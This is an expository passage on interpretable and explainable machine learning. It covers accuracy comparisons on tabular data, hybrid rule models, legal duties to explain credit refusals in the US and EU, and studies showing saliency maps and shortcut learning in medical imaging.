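*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared such models with older methods in 386 evaluations drawn from four collections of datasets. The last column below is calculated from each collection's results, weighted by its number of datasets.

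| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% |

EBM was about one point less accurate than CatBoost on average, and the two were almost equally accurate on two of the collections. This agrees fairly well with the earlier comparisons. But EBM was 3.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and on TALENT the difference was 5.1 points.

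The researchers gave each model at most 1,600 training cases. Under the reasoning about limited data, this should have helped the simpler models, but that reasoning assumes that a model learns only from the dataset it is given. A foundation model also uses what it learned from other tables. The results might differ with 100,000 cases, because EBM would have more to learn from. But for small datasets, the claim that black boxes have no real advantage on tabular data is now out of date.

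### Interactions, images and text

Simple models lose the most accuracy when the outcome depends on how features combine. Suppose that half of a lender's customers have high debt, half have a late payment, and the two are independent. Customers with exactly one of these problems default, and the rest repay. Neither feature alone helps predict default, so the best-fitting additive model gives every customer a 50% risk. A decision tree with four branches, however, predicts every outcome correctly.

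Trees have limits too. If customers defaulted whenever they had an odd number of 20 possible problems, a perfect tree would need over a million branches, while a small neural network could represent the rule. Yet the rule is easy to follow once a feature counts the problems. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses therefore depends partly on whether people can find the right features, which is why Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features.

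Nobody has written down a short list of features for photographs that works as well as the features a network learns. An additive model of the raw pixels would give each pixel its own curve, regardless of its neighbours, so it could not recognise even a simple edge that could appear anywhere in the picture. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that using only a few pixels would make no sense.

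Rudin's alternative is to build part of the explanation into the network. A prototype network learns typical parts of training images for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how similar parts of the picture are to these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from, though they are harder to train. Researchers have built similar models for mammograms.

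Unlike a heat map, the comparison with prototypes is part of how the network reaches its prediction. But ordinary network layers calculate the similarities, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched one throat with another, and how much this added to the score, but not whether it matched their colour, shape or lighting. The result is therefore better evidence that image networks can be made partly interpretable with little loss of accuracy than that they can be made fully interpretable with so little loss.

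The accuracy gap is much wider for language. No model that people can follow from input to output comes close to a leading language model at answering questions or writing software. OpenAI's small sparse language models were only a first step toward such a model.

### Linear formulas guided by a black box

Eisenberg and colleagues tried to recover most of a foundation model's accuracy with a formula that people can read. Their method, TICL³, works in four steps:

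1. TabICLv2 predicts the outcome of each training case without seeing that case's own label.
2. TICL³ fits one linear model to all these predictions.
3. For each new case, it finds the 400 training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one made on them.
4. It adds the two linear models together and uses the result to make the prediction.

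TICL³ would give an applicant a formula with one weight per feature, and the contributions would add up exactly to the score behind the decision. This formula makes the prediction itself, whereas LIME's linear model, also fitted around one case, explains a prediction made by a separate black box. On average, TICL³ was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 evaluations.

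It is unclear how interpretable this makes the whole system. TabICLv2 chooses the similar cases, and the formula doesn't show why it chose them. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction, because changing it may change which cases the system retrieves and therefore all the other weights. Two similar applicants may also get quite different formulas.

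The part guided by the black box also provides much of the accuracy. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time. Adding the second model, fitted to the retrieved cases, raised this to 89.9%. People can follow the last step of the calculation but not the black-box-guided retrieval that the improvement depends on.

### Hybrids and who gets the readable part

Another approach uses simple rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example for predicting reoffending:

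1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no new offence.
4. Otherwise, let a random forest decide.

A developer can choose how much accuracy to risk for more interpretability by changing how many cases the rules must cover. But the rules may cover a much larger share of some groups than of others. In this example, nobody under 24 can get a decision from the rules.

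Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such differences for four ways of training hybrids, on three datasets about reoffending, income and employment. They trained about 10,000 hybrids with each method and kept those nearly as accurate as the best. Differences between groups defined by age, sex or race were common. In several cases they approached 100 percentage points, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. The differences were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, the rules were generally less likely to decide the cases of African-American defendants than those of other defendants.

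The researchers then changed two of the training methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points on the training data. This greatly reduced the differences in coverage on new cases and had little effect on accuracy. The large Rashomon set helps because it gives the search many other models to choose from.

Having so many good models also creates a problem for individuals, which the change did not solve. For some people, about half of the equally accurate hybrids used the rules and half used the random forest. Whether they could read the reasons for a decision depended on which hybrid the developer happened to train.

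## Explaining credit decisions

A refused loan applicant in the United States gets a letter with a few short phrases, such as "length of employment", rather than the model's formula or a table of attributions. Each phrase corresponds to a reason code, an entry in a list that the lender prepared in advance. Lenders wrote such letters long before they used neural networks. A lender that switches to a black-box model still has to write them, and often uses a post-hoc method to choose the reasons.

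### From a score to a refusal letter

On a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each feature, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. The reasons can come straight from the points. A black box has no separate points for each feature, so the lender uses attributions instead:

1. The model estimates the applicant's risk, and the lender compares it with its limit.
2. The lender chooses a person or group to compare the applicant with, which sets the baseline, and calculates an attribution for each feature.
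3. It sets aside the features that lowered the risk, since they can't be reasons for a refusal.
4. It groups features that describe the same thing and adds up their attributions.
5. It ranks the groups and keeps the top few.
6. It looks up the reason code for each group and prints the phrase.

Grouping can change which reason comes first. Suppose a black box gives one applicant these attributions, in percentage points of risk:

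| Feature | Attribution | Phrase on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | +8 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
| Late payments in the past six months | +6 | Delinquent credit obligations |
| Late payments in the past two years | +5 | Delinquent credit obligations |
| Time in present job | +3 | Length of employment |
| Savings | −4 | None |

Debt comes first if the lender ranks the features separately, but the two late-payment features come first if it groups them, because together they total 11 points. Grouping makes sense because printing the same phrase twice would waste space, but the lender decides which features belong together.

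The choice of comparison group matters as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the US rules on refusal letters, accepts various ways of selecting reasons. Its official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two for scoring systems. A lender can find the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. An invented scorecard shows that the two can disagree:

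| Feature | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 25 | 32 |
| Payment record | 20 | 33 | 45 |

The applicant falls short by 15 points on debt and 13 on payment record when compared with people near the pass mark, so debt ranks first. She falls short by 22 points on debt and 25 on payment record when compared with all applicants, so payment record ranks first. The lender may use either order.

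SHAP is a natural extension of these methods. Features on a scorecard don't interact, so interventional SHAP gives exactly these shortfalls if its baseline is the same group of people. A black box with interactions doesn't assign points to each feature, so there are none to compare. The commentary also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for such a model.

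### Which reason comes first

The toy lender's refused applicant has high debt and a late payment, and SHAP, LIME and the gradient all give these two factors equal scores. Under the commentary, the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, so it must list both and decide which to put first.

The lender could break the tie by comparing the applicant with accepted people close to its limit, as the commentary allows for scorecards. These people have exactly one problem and a risk of 0.20. The applicant differs from someone who has only the debt by her late payment, so the late payment gets the whole 0.30 difference in risk. If she is compared with someone who has only a late payment, the debt gets the whole difference. If 80% of the comparison group have only the debt, the late payment gets 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and the debt gets 0.06.

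| Comparison | Debt | Late payment | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with neither problem | 0.20 | 0.20 | Lender's choice |
| Accepted people near the limit, 80% with only debt | 0.06 | 0.24 | Late payment |
| Accepted people near the limit, 80% with only a late payment | 0.24 | 0.06 | Debt |

The order of the reasons therefore depends on the lender's other customers, although the applicant and the formula are the same in every row. This order could affect what she does next. She can pay off the debt but can't undo the late payment, so if the letter lists the late payment first, she may think she can only wait. She can't learn from either order that the lender would accept her if she had only one of the two problems, which a counterfactual explanation would show.

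The second toy lender, whose model ignores late payments, faces a legal problem if it uses conditional SHAP. When late payments and debt always occur together, this method attributes as much of the prediction to late payments as to debt. A letter based on those scores would list the late payment as a reason, but the commentary requires reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. This lender needs an interventional method, or it could take the reasons directly from its model's formula.

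### The law in the United States

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that her score was too low.

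Under the commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which requires faithfulness, not just fidelity. But the commentary requires very little detail. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time. It must disclose a real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons to give, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

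A lender that refuses credit must explain its own decision. If it used a credit score produced by someone else, a separate law also requires it to disclose that score and the key factors that lowered it, but listing those factors doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the decision.

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to complex models. The CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm's complexity prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. The CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when its phrases don't match their actual reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

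The withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest statement that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from explaining a refusal, but it didn't repeal the Act or the regulation, and the commentary has no exception for complex models. Regulation B changed in 2026, but none of the changes concerns refusal letters. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), amendments in effect since 21 July removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes.

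A letter can meet all these requirements and still hide a proxy for unfair lending. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A letter citing "length of employment" would accurately name such a feature without showing what it stood in for.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help someone whose record contains another person's missed payment, but it won't show her how much each entry counted in the decision.

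### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also examine how banks manage their models, but their current guidance contains little about explanations. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions interpretability once, in a passage on checking whether a model's design is sound. The regulators suggest that, for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory.

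That suggestion is for the bank's own reviewers and does not set a standard for what an applicant should be told. Supervisors cannot criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, and under it a bank that buys a model should understand the model's design even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

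The regulators left generative AI out of scope because it is changing quickly. A language model that drafts refusal letters would therefore fall outside the guidance, although the letters would still have to give accurate reasons. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). By November the OCC was giving its examiners a new framework for reviewing AI, PYMNTS reports.

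### The law in the European Union

European law requires more than a list of factors. When a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

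An Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same calculation over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court said the right exists so that people can contest decisions, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons for them. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain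 how it had reached the actual result, including why that differed from the result it had given CK.

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and unlike a US reason code, it would describe how a feature affected the decision. The judgment doesn't choose between LIME, SHAP and other methods, but a surrogate that matches the model's outputs while using different features would be hard to describe as the procedure "actually applied".

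Companies can't refuse to explain a credit decision simply by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to solely automated ones, but the Court held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). A newer consumer credit law has a wider scope. Since 20 November 2026, consumers have been able to request a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of their personal data, even if a person also took part. They can also request human intervention and a review of the decision.

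Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the first of these now start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

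Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before the other high-risk rules start. The delay should make little difference to most refused borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and the GDPR and the consumer credit rules are both in force.

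### The FICO challenge

Lenders could avoid much of this difficulty by using interpretable models, where the reasons for a decision can be read from the model itself. FICO unintentionally tested that option in its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a home. Each record had 23 features, mostly from credit reports. Entrants had to predict whether each person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions.

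A team that included Rudin, at Duke University, entered an interpretable model in FICO's competition, although FICO expected entrants to train a black box and then explain it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent credit inquiries. The model computes a risk score for each group and combines the ten scores into one estimate. A loan officer can see which groups raised an applicant's estimated risk and which feature within a group was responsible.

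The model was about as accurate as the neural networks and other black boxes that the team trained on the same records. Those black boxes were all correct somewhat more than 70% of the time. FICO gave the team a special recognition award. First prize went to three IBM researchers, whose entry was also interpretable because it used short logical rules.

This is good evidence that a lender with similar data should try an interpretable model before it buys a black box. But FICO had already turned the raw credit reports into meaningful features, and interpretable models do best on data like that. One of those features was a risk estimate that combined other markers, and the Duke model doesn't show how that estimate was calculated. The challenge also took place before tabular foundation models gave black boxes a clearer lead on small datasets.

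On much larger lending datasets, complex models do have an advantage. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) predicted defaults on millions of US mortgages, and its random forest reached an AUC of about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for logistic regression. Even that difference could be worth a lot of money to a lender with a large portfolio. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from switching to the random forest. Because the comparison was with logistic regression, it also doesn't show how much of the advantage a more flexible interpretable model would have kept.

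### Testing explanation tools on credit models

A lender that uses a black box needs to know whether its explanation software finds the right reasons for a decision. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, and researchers at Stanford University investigated this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They tested tools from seven companies and open-source methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models that predicted default from credit bureau records. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks.

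There is no list of correct reasons for a black box's decisions, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They changed the features a tool had identified as the main causes of a refusal and measured how much the applicant's predicted risk fell. They also compared the features that different tools selected for the same applicants.

Some tools reliably found features that mattered, even in the complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best on every test. Tools could also give an applicant different reasons for the same model's decision. The researchers concluded that lenders had to choose a tool carefully and understand how to use it, because the results depended on both the tool and its use.

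The results contradict the claim that nobody can find accurate reasons for a black box's credit decisions, but they also show that buying an explanation tool doesn't guarantee accurate ones. Some of the disagreement between tools may be harmless, since credit records contain many overlapping features and two different lists can both be reasonable. This kind of test also can't break the tie between the toy applicant's two problems, because a tool that named only one would do equally well with either.

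### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for legal duties like these. Their paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguishes situations by the interests of the people involved. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants an accurate explanation. When a lender explains a refusal, it may want to avoid a complaint, while the applicant wants grounds to make one.

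The argument then relies on the ambiguity of explanations. The lender chooses the method, its settings and the baseline, and there is usually no single correct explanation to check the result against. The lender can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best, and the applicant can't prove it wrong because it is correct by the standards of the chosen method. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this if several defensible explanations remained.

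For example, the toy lender might know that its records of late payments contain errors. To discourage applicants from looking into them, it could choose a comparison group that puts debt first, and every number behind the letter would still be correct. Dun & Bradstreet's conduct suggests the concern is realistic, whatever the company's motives, because the information it gave CK pointed to the opposite of the decision she wanted to challenge.

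Regulators could stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant by fixing the method, the comparison group, the grouping of features and the random seed before the lender receives any applications. The US commentary currently accepts any of several methods. Even if regulators fixed these choices, the lender could still train several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations looked best.

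Audits can narrow the choice further. An auditor with access to the model can recalculate the reasons on a sample of letters, try other baselines and check how often the top reason changes. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this much access hardly needs post-hoc explanations. To look for discrimination, for instance, she can change an applicant's recorded sex and see whether the decision changes. This is a strong point about auditors, but applicants can't query the model, and a letter is more useful to them if someone independent has checked a sample of similar letters.

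SmarterArticles describes a related objection by three researchers in Germany, who argue that the most popular methods can't show an applicant whether the decision about her was wrong. This is true of attributions, but an applicant doesn't always need to judge the model. If a letter lists a bankruptcy and she has never been bankrupt, she can dispute the record regardless of where the bankruptcy ranks on the list.

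## Explaining readings of medical images

A radiologist sees a model's output while she is still deciding on a diagnosis, so she can check it against the scan. To check it, she needs to know where the suspected finding is, what about its appearance led to the model's diagnosis, and whether the model is unreliable on similar scans. The radiologists surveyed in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) wanted models to focus on clinically relevant features and to offer several kinds of explanation, including scores, heat maps and written reasons. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, reports that clinicians find explanations especially important when a system disagrees with them. They most often get a heat map, which shows a location but not what the network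 detected there or how far to trust the prediction.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

A network that has learned a shortcut (a spurious cue, like the snow behind the wolves) can do well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect pneumonia. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861.

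The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the combined score therefore probably came from identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. The AUC was 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

To test this explanation, the team trained networks on samples that all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two sources.

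| Pneumonia rate in the training sample | AUC on new X-rays from the same sources | AUC on Indiana X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network scored in the usual test and the worse it did in Indiana.

Heat maps played a small part in this discovery, as it was the tests on outside X-rays that showed something was wrong. The team then trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of that network marked the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right. The tokens were the most obvious clue, but on average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify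 the source with at least 95% certainty.

Another network made no errors in distinguishing portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards. Zech and colleagues found out why only by looking through the images. The emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its images were stored with black and white reversed.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

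Heat maps contributed more in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers of several COVID-19 networks had taken their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

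The team then looked for the cause in three ways:

1. They made heat maps with a form of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.
2. They trained another pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, but they also altered the markers and the borders.
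3. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Each prediction moved towards the diagnosis that the new marker was associated with, and by much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

The heat maps suggested what to test, and the swap showed that the network used the markers. The poor result at other hospitals was still the first sign of trouble. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at a new hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work everywhere. For example, Zech and colleagues note that doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network might learn to look for drains. It could then score well at every hospital but miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

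A drain is in a particular place in an X-ray, so a heat map could reveal that a network relies on it. Other shortcuts, such as blur, affect the whole image, so a heat map has no single spot to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a dataset for one suspected property. It reports that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These checks can detect shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic network, but they cover only the properties somebody thought to include.

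According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network, and more data doesn't necessarily solve it.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists' marks

If a heat map is to tell a radiologist where a finding is, it should mark roughly the place that another radiologist would. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines to show how well people do. The team used two measures:

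- **Overlap** is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either.
- **Hit rate** is how often the map's highest point falls inside the reference outline.

A map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In one example, a map of fluid around the lungs counted as a hit although its overlap was only 0.078.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. Its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and its overlap was 24.0% lower in the published paper (26.6% in the preprint). It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. The maps could also be poor when the networks predicted well. The networks detected tubes and other medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

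The comparison included only X-rays that the networks had classified correctly, so wrong diagnoses don't explain the gap. But Saporta and colleagues point out that either the heat map or the network could be at fault.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) also compared saliency maps with a network trained on radiologists' outlines or boxes to locate the disease, and with an "average" mask that was the same for every patient. The mask was made by combining all the marked regions in the training and validation images. The scores below combine how much of the highlighted area was diseased with how much of the diseased area was highlighted, and a perfect score is 1.

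| Source of the marks | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heat-map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was significantly better than the average mask at showing a doctor where to look. The average mask is made without using the patient's image.

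XRAI had a different weakness. Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights and tested whether the new map differed from the original as much as two patients' maps differ from each other. XRAI's maps stayed too similar to the originals on both datasets. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both, although the last two had failed the test by Adebayo and colleagues. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the images and on how much change the tester requires.

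The team also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.98. Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, so low repeatability doesn't prove that a map is wrong. But if a hospital retrains its network, the explanations could change even if the diagnoses stay the same.

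Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want to show where a disease is should train a network to locate it. This is sensible, but it requires radiologists to mark thousands of images. The resulting outline also doesn't show what the diagnostic network used to make its prediction.

Recent results are mixed. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the slice containing the lesion, and none marked its core. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images of the lungs. Poor localisation is therefore common but not inevitable, and a hospital can't assume that a method will work on its scans just because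 it worked on others.

### Heat maps as a warning of errors

Even an inaccurate saliency map could be useful if it looked worse when the prediction was wrong, because a radiologist could then treat an odd map as a warning. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. They trained both on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model.

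A warning would have been valuable, because between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms. The models also made different mistakes at different hospitals. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, but the cut-off chosen at NIH did not suit them.

For each map, the team calculated what they call enrichment:

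enrichment = share of the map's total score inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

A map that spreads its score evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the score, the enrichment is 1.6. The team then tested how well enrichment separated correct findings from false alarms, and whether it added information beyond the model's confidence, which the team measured mainly by how far the prediction was from the cut-off.

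Confidence alone was only a moderate guide, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69 for the convolutional network. Adding enrichment never raised the AUC for either model by more than about 0.01. At NIH, the convolutional network's heat maps were slightly more concentrated on the chest when its prediction was wrong, but in Hanoi they were more concentrated when it was right. A warning system tuned at NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with the heat maps than without them.

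| Which of the convolutional network's findings to keep | False alarms at NIH | False alarms in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| The half with the highest enrichment | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| The half with the highest confidence | Not given | 42.1% |

Both models' maps passed the weight-randomisation test, so a map can depend on what the network learned and still be of little use for judging whether the network is right. Enrichment is a crude measure because it doesn't measure whether a map marks the correct part of the lung, but the maps were also poor at that. On the Stanford X-rays that radiologists had marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their monitoring on model confidence.

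### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

A radiologist might still combine a heat map with her own reading of the scan and catch errors that no formula would. Such checks are needed because wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were deliberately wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

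Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect against such errors, in a randomised study that Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models the team had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half the participants also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these marked irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in old age.

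Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by about two points, which could easily be chance. The uncertainty range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Most of the harm in the study remained when the heat map highlighted the fault. Jabbour, quoted by Malcom and Smith, says a clinician has to understand what an explanation means. Someone who sees a highlighted bone, for example, must first work out that the model is estimating the patient's age.

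Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged about 60% to have a high risk of bias. Some studies also compared explained advice with no advice, so the benefit they attributed to the explanation included the benefit of the advice itself.

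The better studies were less encouraging:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.
- In a working emergency department, 45 doctors received accurate predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.
- For 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made their diagnoses less accurate, but had no effect on trust.

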